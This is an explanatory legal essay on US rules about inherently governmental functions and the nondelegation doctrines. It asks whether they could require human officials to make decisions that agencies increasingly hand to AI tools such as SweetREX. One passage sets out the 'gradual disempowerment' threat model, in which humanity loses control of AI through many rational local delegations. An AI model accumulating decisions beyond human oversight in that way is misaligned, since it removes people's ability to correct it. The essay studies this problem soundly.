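# Inherently governmental functions and nondelegation doctrine as precedents for reserving decisions to humans

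## What the rules forbid and why they are invoked for AI

Public law limits how far the holders of public power may hand it to someone else. In the United States, a federal contracting rule bars contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions", which are so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform them. American courts also apply two nondelegation doctrines. The public nondelegation doctrine stops Congress from giving its lawmaking power to another branch of government, and the private nondelegation doctrine stops government from giving unsupervised public power to a private person or body. Courts in Israel, Australia and Europe have decided related cases. The judges and legislators who made most of this law were thinking of human recipients, such as a contractor, a trade association or a junior clerk. Now that agencies use AI systems in their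 decisions, lawyers and AI researchers ask whether the same law requires humans to make some decisions, or could do so. A reservation rule is a legal rule that requires a human official to make a particular kind of decision.

### Who may end a disability benefit

Congress directed the Commissioner of Social Security to decide who is entitled to payments under the main American disability benefit scheme, but the commissioner does not read the files. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1976, a state agency had sent George Eldridge a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that he was no longer disabled. The Social Security Administration accepted that conclusion and stopped his payments.

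The conclusion could instead come from a junior federal employee, a company under contract, a private medical board, or an AI system that processes the same questionnaire and reports. The letter to Eldridge could be identical. Whether it lawfully ends his benefit depends on several easily confused questions: who Congress gave the power to, whether that official may delegate it, whether anyone has actually delegated it, and who can challenge the decision in court.

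An agency has only the powers that the legislature delegates to it. Congress may delegate the power to make rules only if it also supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, adds that Congress must be extremely explicit on questions of major significance. The Supreme Court has applied the intelligible-principle requirement leniently, and has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. The limits of a particular grant of power constrain agencies more often. An official who acts outside those limits acts ultra vires, without legal authority and therefore without legal effect. In principle, if someone without the power to end a benefit sends a termination letter, the benefit continues, regardless of the recipient's health.

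Statutes also vary in how much they leave to the person who decides. If a statute stops payments at a fixed age, a clerk and a spreadsheet will stop them on the same day. Other statutes give officials discretion, the freedom to choose among lawful outcomes, such as when an official decides whether fairness requires the agency to let someone keep money it paid by mistake. Eldridge's case falls between these two kinds. Whether he could work had a correct answer, but two careful officials could read the same medical reports and disagree about it.

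Lawyers call it subdelegation when an official or agency passes on a power it holds. An old maxim holds that a delegate may not delegate, but no large agency could function if courts took it literally. American federal courts presume that Congress lets an agency head delegate work to subordinates but not to outside bodies. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency needs Congress's affirmative authorisation before it hands its decisions to an outside body. The state agency in Eldridge's case was an outside body, and Congress had authorised its role. An AI system is neither a subordinate official nor, in any ordinary sense, an outside body, so neither presumption clearly covers it.

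These rules matter only if someone has passed power on, which can be hard to establish. An official who asks a doctor for an opinion still makes the decision. But if the official approves four hundred terminations in an afternoon because a doctor or a program recommended them, the approval is only nominal, because the official has used the formal power to decide without examining the cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, finds that a "human in the loop" is an unsatisfactory safeguard because people do not always review automated decisions meaningfully.

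The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, met the same difficulty when it wrote its rules on AI. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. This test is meant for managing risk and does not settle who legally made a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies listed 110 uses that OMB's policy presumes to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Many said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal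 basis when it informs a human, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. A test based on whether AI is part of the process would be easier to enforce, but it would also cover a great many systems that officials merely consult.

### Getting the decision before a judge

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy. Someone whose benefit has stopped has such an injury, but a citizen who simply objects to machines exercising public power ordinarily does not. There may therefore be no one who can go to court to enforce a limit on delegation that protects the public at large.

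Eldridge's complaint was about procedure. The Constitution forbids government to take a person's property or liberty without due process of law, which usually means notice and a fair chance to be heard. The Supreme Court weighed Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of error and the likely value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. It held that the agency could stop the payments first and offer a full hearing afterwards. Because this test depends heavily on accuracy and cost, an agency's case would be weaker if it used an error-prone program and could be stronger if the program were very accurate.

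A claimant may also challenge the agency's reasoning. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act, courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". (Social Security claimants sue under a separate provision, and the court asks whether substantial evidence supports the agency's findings.) Judges who lack the expertise to say whether an agency was right can still check that it considered the evidence and gave reasons. Caputo explains that in hard look review, the agency must give its true reasons and may not invent plausible ones afterwards.

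These arguments lead to different remedies. An agency that loses because its reasoning was arbitrary may be free to run the same program again and explain the result better, but one that loses because the wrong decision-maker decided must send the case to the right one. Only the second kind of ruling can reserve a decision to a human, and it does so only if the law names a human as the right decision-maker.

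### Why public power stays with officials

The reason lawyers give most often is accountability to voters. Voters choose a president and a Congress, the president appoints the heads of agencies, and those heads supervise the staff who handle the files. The chain is long, and most of the people in it never face an election. Caputo describes agencies as more expert than the legislature that created them and the courts that review them, and sometimes misaligned with their public purpose because of industry capture or internal pressures. Still, officials at each level can demand an explanation from those below them, and a voter who dislikes a wave of terminations knows whom to blame.

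Another reason is to keep private interests out of the decision. A current pilot in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, illustrates this concern. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that private technology companies handle the reviews, that the agency in charge invited them to use AI, and that they can earn a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Within three months, the agency had written to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials that it questioned. One safeguard is that a human clinician must review every denial, but this does not change who profits from a refusal. Another is that a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins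 on appeal. This reduces the financial incentive to refuse, but only when patients appeal.

The company that builds an AI system has financial interests, even though the system itself has none. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses whose origins agencies disclosed. The concern about private interest therefore extends to systems that officials run themselves, if a vendor chose the training data or set the thresholds.

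Officials also owe reasons to the person affected, and opinion divides on how well AI can provide them. Brookings points out that administrators can trace a surprising result from an ordinary database query step by step, whereas an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit may be hard to explain or reproduce. Caputo argues that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people are, and that techniques for inspecting a model's workings might one day offer a better guarantee than anyone gets from a human agency. The disagreement is partly technical and partly about what reasons are for. A machine could supply them if their purpose is to let Eldridge find and challenge the mistake in his file, but a better explanation from the machine does not help if he is owed an answer from someone who takes responsibility for what happens to him.

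### AI in federal agencies, and the fear of gradual loss of control

US agencies already use AI on a large scale. The government's inventory for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, lists more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies, by Brookings' count. That is 69% more than a year earlier and five times the number in 2023. Some of these uses are only planned; Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number that agencies had deployed or piloted at 1,818. Some of the growth also comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it began to report research projects, according to FedScoop, which also notes that the inventory leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Many of the uses are back-office work, but about half of the Social Security Administration's, 17 in all, support services to the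 public and the processing of benefits. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and for more than 85% of those in operation they left out some of the safeguard information that OMB requires. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) interprets the list as a massive transfer of decisions from humans to machines. The inventory is not enough to confirm or refute that, because agencies report on themselves and the entries do not show how far officials rely on a system's output.

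The United States has no national act that defines automated administrative decisions or sets out a legal basis for public authorities to use AI, according to Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026) in *United States*, a chapter in a comparative study of automated administration. Executive orders and OMB memoranda bind federal agencies, but a president can withdraw them, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI. Anyone arguing in federal court that a machine may not end a disability benefit therefore has to rely on older, more general law.

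People who worry about AI's longer-run effects have a further reason to be interested in these rules. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as often a gradual build-up of local delegations, many of them rational, which in extreme cases nobody could reverse. Other researchers call this "gradual disempowerment". On this account, humanity could lose control without anyone seizing power or any single handover looking like a mistake.

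Staff shortages can make human oversight of AI seem impractical to officials. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources. Rojas wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. He was discussing IT systems, not decisions about benefits. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection, speaking at the same event, favoured keeping humans in the loop. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, where the work does include benefits, officials said in July that AI would not replace human claims processors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials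 say*, also reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees had seen claims tools produce incorrect information.

A manager who compares humans and machines on cost and accuracy, one programme at a time, may choose the machine every time, and may be right by that measure. A reservation rule excludes some decisions from the comparison, so the manager cannot hand them to a machine to shorten a queue. Delegation law is also attractive because courts already apply it and it has a long record of disputes over experts who know more than their overseers.

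Caputo applies that record to decisions about how to govern AI itself. Under clear instructions, an AI system might do the research, propose the level of risk at which a developer must run a full safety evaluation, and give its reasons. An accountable human would then accept or reject the proposal. Other matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need human design or close human oversight because lives depend on them. Caputo also uses administrative law to argue for delegation. Congress delegates power to agencies because it cannot do their work, and it would lose the benefit of having them if it intervened in every technical choice. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that in many areas administrative law does not fit the problems of governing AI.

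## The US rule on inherently governmental functions

Unlike either nondelegation doctrine, the federal contracting rule includes a written list of decisions that government employees must make themselves. The list began as a limit on outsourcing, and the rule still governs purchasing. The rule is therefore detailed about contracts but offers little to someone like Eldridge who wants to challenge a decision.

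### From outsourcing policy to a ban

OMB's Circular A-76, which dates from 1966, set out when agencies should buy services from private firms instead of doing the work themselves. It favoured private supply but excluded governmental work. The codified *Part 7* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, summarises the 2003 version of the circular, under which government personnel perform inherently governmental activities and commercial activities face competition. In practice, an agency's staff competed with companies to keep their own work. Congress has blocked new competitions since 2009.

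The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP), a unit of OMB, wrote a policy letter on inherently governmental functions in 1992. A rule in the Federal Register (1996) brought the letter's requirements into the FAR, and the 2003 circular later superseded the letter. In 1998 Congress passed the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act, which makes agencies publish a yearly inventory of the work they do that is not inherently governmental. The act defines the term so that agencies know what to leave out, but it does not itself forbid agencies to contract anything out.

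The 2003 circular reserved activities that required "substantial" discretion, a word that does not appear in the FAIR Act, so the government had more than one definition. In 2008 Congress told OMB to settle on a single one. OFPP responded in September 2011 with Policy Letter 11-01, which adopts the FAIR Act's wording. The published letter was mistakenly addressed only to civilian agencies. OFPP's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2012) corrected the error, so the letter also covers defence agencies.

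By statute, a function is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest as to require performance" by federal employees. Such functions include exercising discretion in applying federal authority and making value judgments in decisions for the government, including judgments about payments and entitlements. They also include interpreting and executing the laws in ways that bind the United States by contract, regulation or order, advance its interests through military, diplomatic or court action, or significantly affect the life, liberty or property of private persons. Controlling federal employees, property and funds counts too. Giving officials information, advice or recommendations normally does not, and neither does routine internal work such as running a mail room.

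A decision to stop Eldridge's benefit fits this definition because it is a judgment about an entitlement. A contractor could collect the medical reports and recommend an outcome, but a federal employee would have to decide unless Congress provided otherwise.

### The two tests

Agencies may not consider contracting out functions that a statute or the policy letter lists as inherently governmental. OFPP supplied two tests for all other functions, and a function that meets either is inherently governmental.

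Under one test, based on the nature of the function, work is inherently governmental if it involves sovereign powers that only a government has, regardless of how much discretion it requires. OFPP's examples are representing the United States in an intergovernmental body, arresting a person, and sentencing a convicted person to prison. An arrest therefore qualifies even if the warrant leaves the officer no choice.

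The other test concerns discretion. The agency first asks whether the work involves a choice between two or more courses of action, and whether that choice commits the government to one of them. If so, a contractor may do the work only if existing policies or orders both specify a range of acceptable decisions and subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight and, whenever necessary, final approval by agency officials. For example, a company could be allowed to screen disability files against detailed medical criteria if an official checked its findings, but not if its letters went straight to claimants and no official could intervene.

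OFPP allowed contractors to exercise some judgment, such as deciding whom to consult, which research to pursue and which conclusions to stress. They may do this if their task is to develop options or carry out a course that someone else has chosen, and if an official can override them.

Agencies apply the tests to individual tasks. OFPP explained in the Federal Register that one function can include tasks in every category. When an agency chooses a supplier, for example, awarding the contract is inherently governmental, preparing the technical evaluation is closely associated with that decision, and checking that the documents are in the file is neither. The examples below come from the chart that OFPP published with the letter.

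| Function | Federal employees only | Federal employees or contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Setting budget policy and deciding what to request | Workforce modelling, fact finding and cost analysis |
| Policy and regulation | Determining the content and application of policies and regulations | Drafting policy documents and regulations; analysing options |
| Hiring | Interviewing and selecting people for federal jobs | Screening résumés under agency guidelines |
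| Choosing a contractor | Deciding whether prices are reasonable, voting on the selection board and awarding the contract | Preparing the technical evaluation, advising without a vote and drafting the price negotiation memorandum |
| Managing a contract | Ordering changes, approving performance evaluations and terminating the contract | Collecting information, analysing performance and recommending a rating |

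Work in the right-hand column is "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. Agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for this work. If they hire a contractor instead, they must supervise the contractor more closely so that its duties do not expand to include work in the left-hand column.

### When a draft is nearly the decision

Assisting differs from deciding only if the official has a real choice. In the passage most relevant to AI, OFPP's letter therefore bars a contractor from doing work if its involvement is so extensive, or its work product so close to a final agency product, that it effectively pre-empts federal officials' decision-making process, discretion or authority.

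The word "effectively" means that an official's formal power to say no is not enough, so this is a rule against nominal sign-off. Either of the two conditions is sufficient. A contractor can pre-empt a decision by sitting in on every stage of it, even if it writes none of the final document, or by delivering a finished text, even if it never meets the official.

OFPP gave no measure of how close is too close. The letter sets no minimum time for review and no share of recommendations that officials should reject. It relies on careful contract drafting and on enough trained employees to evaluate the work independently. The chart's explanatory text is a little more concrete, allowing a contractor to prepare a technical evaluation provided the government has "sufficient time and knowledge to independently evaluate alternative recommendations". An official who lacks the time or knowledge, or who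 sees only one option, is not making the decision in the sense the policy requires. The policy's stated aim is for government to act on the "informed, independent judgments" of officials who are ultimately accountable to the president.

The FAR has its own version of the safeguard. Before an agency seeks bids for services, a responsible official must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. That assessment should emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. Its weakness is that the official makes the determination before the work begins, using only a description of it. If reviewers read every file at first but later approve them in batches, the determination will still describe the plan accurately, but not what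 the reviewers are doing.

### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In April 2025 an executive order directed the government to limit the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound procurement. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, posted a new Part 7 on 4 September and took informal comments until 20 October, according to *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025). A comparison by the law firm Schwabe shows 1,149 insertions and deletions across the part, but few of them change the ban on contracting out inherently governmental work.

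The official *FAR Overhaul* text of Subpart 7.5 keeps the ban but replaces "shall not" with "must not". It also keeps the 20 examples of inherently governmental functions, the written determination, and OMB's power to review how an agency has classified its work. The council condensed the list of borderline services and the explanation above it. Under the old text, such services could come close to being inherently governmental because of their nature, the way the contractor performed them, or the way the government managed them. The new text refers only to the "contractor or Government approach".

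Two of the cuts bear on AI. The old list gave "determining the content and application of regulations" as an example of determining agency policy, and the new one refers only to "deciding the application of regulations". The change probably does not free contractors to decide what regulations contain, because determining agency policy is still on the list, the list is not exhaustive, and the statutory definition covers binding the United States by regulation. The council said the rewrite was meant to use plain language and remove non-essential content. Even so, the deleted word "content" was the most direct support in the FAR for objecting to a regulation that a contractor's system had written.

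The council also emptied Subpart 7.3, which had summarised Circular A-76. This removed the FAR's statement that the government's policy is to perform inherently governmental activities "with Government personnel". Subpart 7.5 still prohibits using contracts for these activities. The two rules have much the same effect for human workers, since anyone who does an agency's work is usually either on its staff or under contract, but an AI system that the agency runs itself is neither.

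Other protections appear in Part 37, which covers service contracts. The *FAR Overhaul* version requires special oversight of contracts for recommendations, analyses or similar work products that can influence government decisions. Agencies must assign enough qualified employees to watch for encroachment after the contract begins, which partly addresses the problem of timing. They must also ensure that documents produced by contractors are marked as contractor products or disclose the contractor's involvement.

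None of this was final in the autumn of 2026, but virtually all agencies had adopted the new text through "class deviations", which let them depart from the codified regulation while it remains in place. Defence contracting officers have used the new text since 1 February 2026 under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 7*. That document adds a stricter statutory condition. The department may contract out the borderline acquisition work on the FAR's list only if its own personnel cannot reasonably be made available. Department personnel must still oversee the contractor and perform every inherently governmental function involved.

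The FAR Council began formal rulemaking in June 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), reports that one of the first four proposed rules would move the text on inherently governmental functions from Part 7 to Part 37, which the council called "a logical home". The comment period closed on 23 July. The council planned 12 proposed rules, and a second round followed in September. Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported on 1 October that Kevin Rhodes had agreed to stay on in a limited role to help finish the overhaul.

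### Guards, tax collectors and contract specialists

The rule has been least effective where agencies already depended on contractors. In September 2007 guards from Blackwater, a company that protected American diplomats in Iraq, killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad. Critics asked why private employees were doing such work. OFPP's 2011 list added combat, along with security operations that directly support combat or take place where the responsible official sees significant potential for fighting. Contractors could still guard diplomats if an official judged that the work would not turn into combat. Neither the codified nor the 2025 version of the FAR's list includes combat itself, though both include commanding military forces, especially leading personnel in combat roles.

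The Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress had created to study contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, concluded in 2011 that asking whether work was inherently governmental gave commanders too little guidance. It wanted agencies to weigh the risks of using contractors even where the law allowed them. Congress had addressed interrogation more directly in 2009 with a statute that generally bars contractors from interrogating wartime prisoners. Naming an activity in a statute leaves an agency much less room for argument than a general definition does.

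Congress can also take work off the list by statute. Under the FAR, collecting taxes and other public money is inherently governmental "unless authorized by statute". Congress authorised the Internal Revenue Service to hire private debt collectors in 2004. The agency ended the programme in 2009, and Congress ordered the agency to restart it in 2015. Nina Olson, who represented taxpayers' interests inside the agency as National Taxpayer Advocate, argued that tax collection was inherently governmental, but that argument had no legal force once Congress had authorised private collection.

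Presidents have also changed which functions count as inherently governmental. In December 2000 Bill Clinton issued an order describing air traffic control as an inherently governmental function, and eighteen months later George W. Bush deleted the phrase, although the controllers' work had not changed.

Auditors have found less flagrant problems in ordinary offices. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined 117 statements of work for professional and management support at the Department of Homeland Security. More than half covered services that closely supported inherently governmental functions, such as policy development. Program officials had generally not assessed the risk that contractors' judgments would influence the government's decisions. In 2008 GAO reported that contractors made up 42% of the contract specialists at an Army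 contracting centre and worked beside federal employees on the same tasks.

These audits show that agencies skipped the assessment that would have told them whether contractors were making the final decisions, although officials in those offices saw the contractors every day. The audits do not prove that contractors were making those decisions. GAO had argued since the early 1990s that the key question was whether an agency kept enough in-house capability to control its policy and management. An agency that has lost that capability can still sign off on a contractor's work without being able to evaluate it.

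### Who can enforce it

The FAR calls its general definition "a policy determination, not a legal determination", which weakens the definition in court. OFPP likewise said it did not intend to create rights that a party could enforce against the United States. Enforcement is therefore mostly internal. Officials write the determinations, agencies settle disagreements about them through their own procedures, and OMB may review the result.

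Among outsiders, companies have the most practical way to challenge a contract under the rule. A business that wants a contract can file a bid protest with GAO or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and can argue that the work is inherently governmental and must not be contracted out. Few have reason to make this argument, because protesters normally want the work themselves, and winning on this ground would mean that no company could have it. In 2006 a man named Brian X. Scott protested against Army plans to buy armed security services in Iraq, partly on the ground that the work was inherently governmental. GAO denied the protest.

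Employees have the opposite incentive but have trouble getting courts to hear their challenges. The air traffic controllers' union spent years challenging the use of private companies to run smaller control towers. In 2011 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the union lacked standing, so the case ended without a ruling on whether the work was governmental.

The FAIR Act provides a separate, narrow challenge. Companies, trade associations and unions may object that an agency wrongly included an activity in its inventory or left one out. An agency official decides the objection, and the objector may appeal within the agency. A successful challenge corrects the inventory but does not cancel a contract or undo a contractor's decisions. GAO found in 2000 that agencies had upheld few challenges in the act's first year.

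This scheme gives members of the public no way to challenge a contractor's decision that affects them. If a contractor had ended Eldridge's benefit, he could not have filed a bid protest. He would have needed some other law, such as the statute that gives the power to the commissioner, to argue that the wrong person had decided.

### Applying the text to AI

Subpart 7.5 does not mention software. Whether it applies to an AI system depends on how the agency obtained the system and what the agency uses it for.

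The rule contains no operative prohibition on in-house automated systems, though its language gives good support to the argument that it forbids them. Suppose that Social Security employees build a program, run it on the agency's computers and let it end benefits. The subpart bars the use of contracts to perform inherently governmental functions, and the agency has used no contract, so the subpart appears not to apply. A lawyer could answer that the statutory definition covers functions that *require* performance by federal employees, and that a program is not an employee. The policy letter's stated purpose, to ensure that "only Federal employees perform" such work, supports that reading. But OFPP wrote the letter under a procurement statute, and said in response to comments that it concerned the relationship between the government and its contractors. The FAIR Act uses the definition only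 to compile inventories.

Suppose instead that the agency pays a company to decide the cases, and the company uses a model to do so. The subpart would still apply, because it covers all contracts for services. A company that could not lawfully decide whether Eldridge was disabled could not do so with a model either, because the agency would still be buying the same determination. Hiring is a plainer example, since the federal list reserves both interviewing and selecting people for federal jobs. A vendor could use a model to screen résumés under agency guidelines, but having the model interview candidates would be hard to reconcile with the text.

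The rule's exceptions are also useful here because they separate calculation from judgment. Contractors may collect park entry fees and similar charges when the amount is "easily calculated or predetermined". They may also examine routine invoices and approve routine responses to freedom of information requests when no judgment is needed about what to release. An agency could buy automation for these tasks without coming close to delegating an inherently governmental function. Using a model to decide which passages of a document to withhold is different, even if most of its answers are right, because that decision requires judgment.

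The most common arrangement falls between the home-made system and the bought decision, with employees using a commercial model under a licence or subscription. It is unclear whether this is a contract for services. The 2025 text of Part 37 defines a service contract as one that "directly engages the time and effort of a contractor" to perform an identifiable task. When an employee types a question into a language model, nobody at the vendor spends time on that task, so the purchase looks more like buying software. The June 2026 proposal revises the definition to refer to contracts whose primary purpose is "obtaining services", according to Wiley. If the council adopts it, a model that returns finished analyses might fit more easily, though the council did not present the change as related to AI.

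Even if such a subscription counts as a service contract, an agency would say that the model only gives advice, which is normally outside the definition. The definition would then cover the model's work only if its advice pre-empted officials' decisions.

### SweetREX and the drafting of regulations

In 2025 staff associated with the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, built an AI tool called SweetREX to find federal regulations the government could repeal. It is named after Christopher Sweet, a university student who had joined the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and worked on the tool there. SweetREX compares regulations with the statutes that authorise them and proposes what to cut or rewrite. The Washington Post reported in July 2025, citing an internal presentation, that the tool had been used for decisions on 1,083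 regulatory sections at HUD in under two weeks, and to write all of the deregulatory text at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

The contracting rule barely applies to the tool itself, because government staff built and ran it. Only the underlying language model came from outside, and buying access to a general-purpose model may not count as a contract for services. The rule would plainly have applied if a consulting firm had delivered the same proposals, even though the consequences for the public could have been identical. HUD would have needed a written determination before it sought bids, and its employees would have had to supervise the firm and decide for themselves what the regulations should contain.

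HUD's process did involve people. WIRED reported in April 2025 that an early version of the exercise produced a spreadsheet of about a thousand rows, in which the system flagged places where a rule seemed to go further than its statute and suggested new wording. Employees who knew the programmes reviewed the entries and had to justify any objections. The department's lawyers were to approve the results.

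On paper this resembles permitted contractor support, with a recommendation followed by review and approval. Under the pre-emption passage, however, the conditions of that review matter. Staff had to review over a thousand sections in under two weeks, or more than a hundred each working day. That pace is not conclusive, since a large enough team could have read them all with care. The requirement to justify disagreement is more troubling, because it makes accepting the tool's recommendations easier than rejecting them. But a HUD employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors and had misread the law in places where the existing wording was correct, so at least some reviewers knew enough to evaluate its output. A proper assessment under the policy letter would need to establish whether they also had the time and authority to reject it.

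The CFPB figure raises a different problem. Under OFPP's chart, contractors may draft regulations, but only officials may determine their content. With a human contractor, the two tasks can in principle be separated, because officials decide what the rule should require and the drafter finds the words. When a model turns a general instruction to reduce burdens into a complete text, it also determines much of the content. An official who approves that text unchanged may have determined nothing beyond the instruction.

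The practice has spread beyond repeal. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an aviation rule that was not yet public. A presenter told staff that the model could do 80% to 90% of the writing, and the department's general counsel said it wanted rules that were "good enough". A high share of machine-written text does not by itself show pre-emption, since much of any regulation is standard material and the rest might contain every important choice. But if officials form their view of the problem by reading the model's draft, the draft has already influenced choices that they are supposed to make independently under the rule on inherently governmental functions.

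### How the rule could change

Before agencies began using language models, the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were ordinary equipment, and so leave policy choices in the design to vendors, without public participation or expert deliberation. They wanted agencies to make those choices through administrative procedures, which would cover some cases that the contracting rule misses. For example, a vendor that sets the score at which a benefits system flags a claimant for investigation may be determining agency policy, even though federal employees run the system afterwards.

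The contracting rule already allows some of this without an amendment. In the written determination, an agency could state which thresholds and objectives a vendor will set and whether employees can change them. Agencies could mark a model's drafts, as they must now mark contractors' documents. Oversight staff could record how often reviewers reject a recommendation and how long they spend on each file, which would provide some of the evidence that the pre-emption standard lacks. OMB's separate rules on agency use of AI require safeguards for high-impact systems, but they do not reserve the decisions on the policy letter's list for humans.

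The rule would need new wording to cover systems that agencies run themselves. The simplest amendment would restore a positive duty for federal employees to perform inherently governmental functions, whether the alternative is a contractor or a machine. It would also have to define "perform", or an official could comply by pressing a button. The obvious candidate for that definition is OFPP's language on pre-emption, with "contractor" replaced by a broader term.

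The FAR is an awkward place for such a duty because it regulates purchases, and the order behind the overhaul limits the FAR to provisions that are required by statute or necessary for sound procurement. OFPP could revise its policy letter more easily, but a later administration could reverse the change. Congress could amend the definition in the FAIR Act, but that act only requires inventories, so Congress would also have to add a prohibition and specify who may sue when an agency ignores it.

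## Private bodies and federal power: from the coal boards to the horse-racing authority

Someone like Eldridge cannot sue under the contracting rule, but can sometimes sue under the Constitution. A company that must obey a private body's rules, or pay a charge that a private body calculated, has the concrete injury that a federal court requires. Since the 1930s such companies have argued that the government had no right to give the private body its power. Their cases, which concern coal, passenger trains, telephone charges and racehorses, are the main American law on how closely an agency must supervise an outsider that does part of its work.

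### The intelligible principle

The public nondelegation doctrine rests on Article I of the Constitution, which gives all federal legislative power to Congress. The intelligible-principle test comes from *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president adjust import duties to offset differences between domestic and foreign production costs. Courts applying the test now ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy and the limits of the power it delegated.

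Two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute of 1933, failed this test in 1935. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped in excess of state quotas. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, the Court found no standard in the statute for when he should do so. The other let trade associations draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, which became binding once the president approved them. A jury had convicted the Schechter brothers, Brooklyn poultry sellers, of breaking one of these codes. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, the Court threw out the convictions, partly because Congress had set no real standard for what a code should contain, and the president's approval could not make up for that.

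No federal statute has failed the test since. The Court has even upheld a power to set "fair and equitable" prices, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) cites to show how flexibly judges apply the test. Congress must give more guidance when an agency's action will affect the whole national economy than when the agency is defining a technical term. Justice Brett Kavanaugh conceded in 2025 that the test "has historically not packed much punch", but thought that newer doctrines served some of the same purpose. Under these doctrines, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they require explicit authority for regulations of major significance.

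### Two coal statutes

The private nondelegation doctrine also dates from the New Deal. In 1935 Congress passed the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act to steady the coal industry, where fierce competition had driven down prices and wages. The Act let the larger producers and the miners set labour terms for everyone. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the nation's miners, those hours bound the rest of the industry. Minimum wages were set in much the same way within each district. A producer that stayed out of the scheme had to pay a 15% tax on its sales, while members got nine-tenths of the tax back.

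In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) the Supreme Court struck the act down. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private persons, whose interests were often adverse to those of others in the same business, rather than to officials, who are presumed to be disinterested. A large mechanised mine, for example, might agree to wages that a smaller competitor could not afford. The Court based this part of its ruling on due process, since the act let some businesses regulate the liberty and property of others. It also held that Congress had no power to regulate miners' hours and wages. The Court abandoned that view of federal power within a few years, but it has never overruled what it said about delegation.

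Congress's replacement, the Bituminous Coal Act of 1937, dropped the rules on hours and wages and regulated prices. Regional boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. The subordination test comes from the wording of *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), in which the Court upheld this scheme because the boards "function subordinately" to the commission, which had "authority and surveillance" over their activities.

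The producers on the boards could still gain from prices that hurt their competitors, and they still knew more about coal than the commissioners did. But under the 1935 act an agreement between private parties bound everyone else, whereas under the 1937 act it had no force until the commission adopted it. The Court held that public control of the final decision was enough of a safeguard against the advisers' private interests. This was generous, since a commission that relies on producers for its figures may struggle to notice when a proposal favours them.

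Private parties may also hold a veto. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a statute that let the secretary of agriculture impose compulsory inspection at a tobacco market only if two-thirds of voting growers approved. The growers could block the government's rule but could not write their own.

### When a company counts as part of the government

The subordination test applies only to private bodies, and a body's legal label does not determine whether it is private. Congress created Amtrak, the national passenger railway, as a corporation and declared that it was not a government agency. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to jointly write standards for passenger trains' performance, including punctuality. Freight railroads own most of the track and must give Amtrak's trains priority. They complained that a private company was helping to regulate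 them, and the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in 2013.

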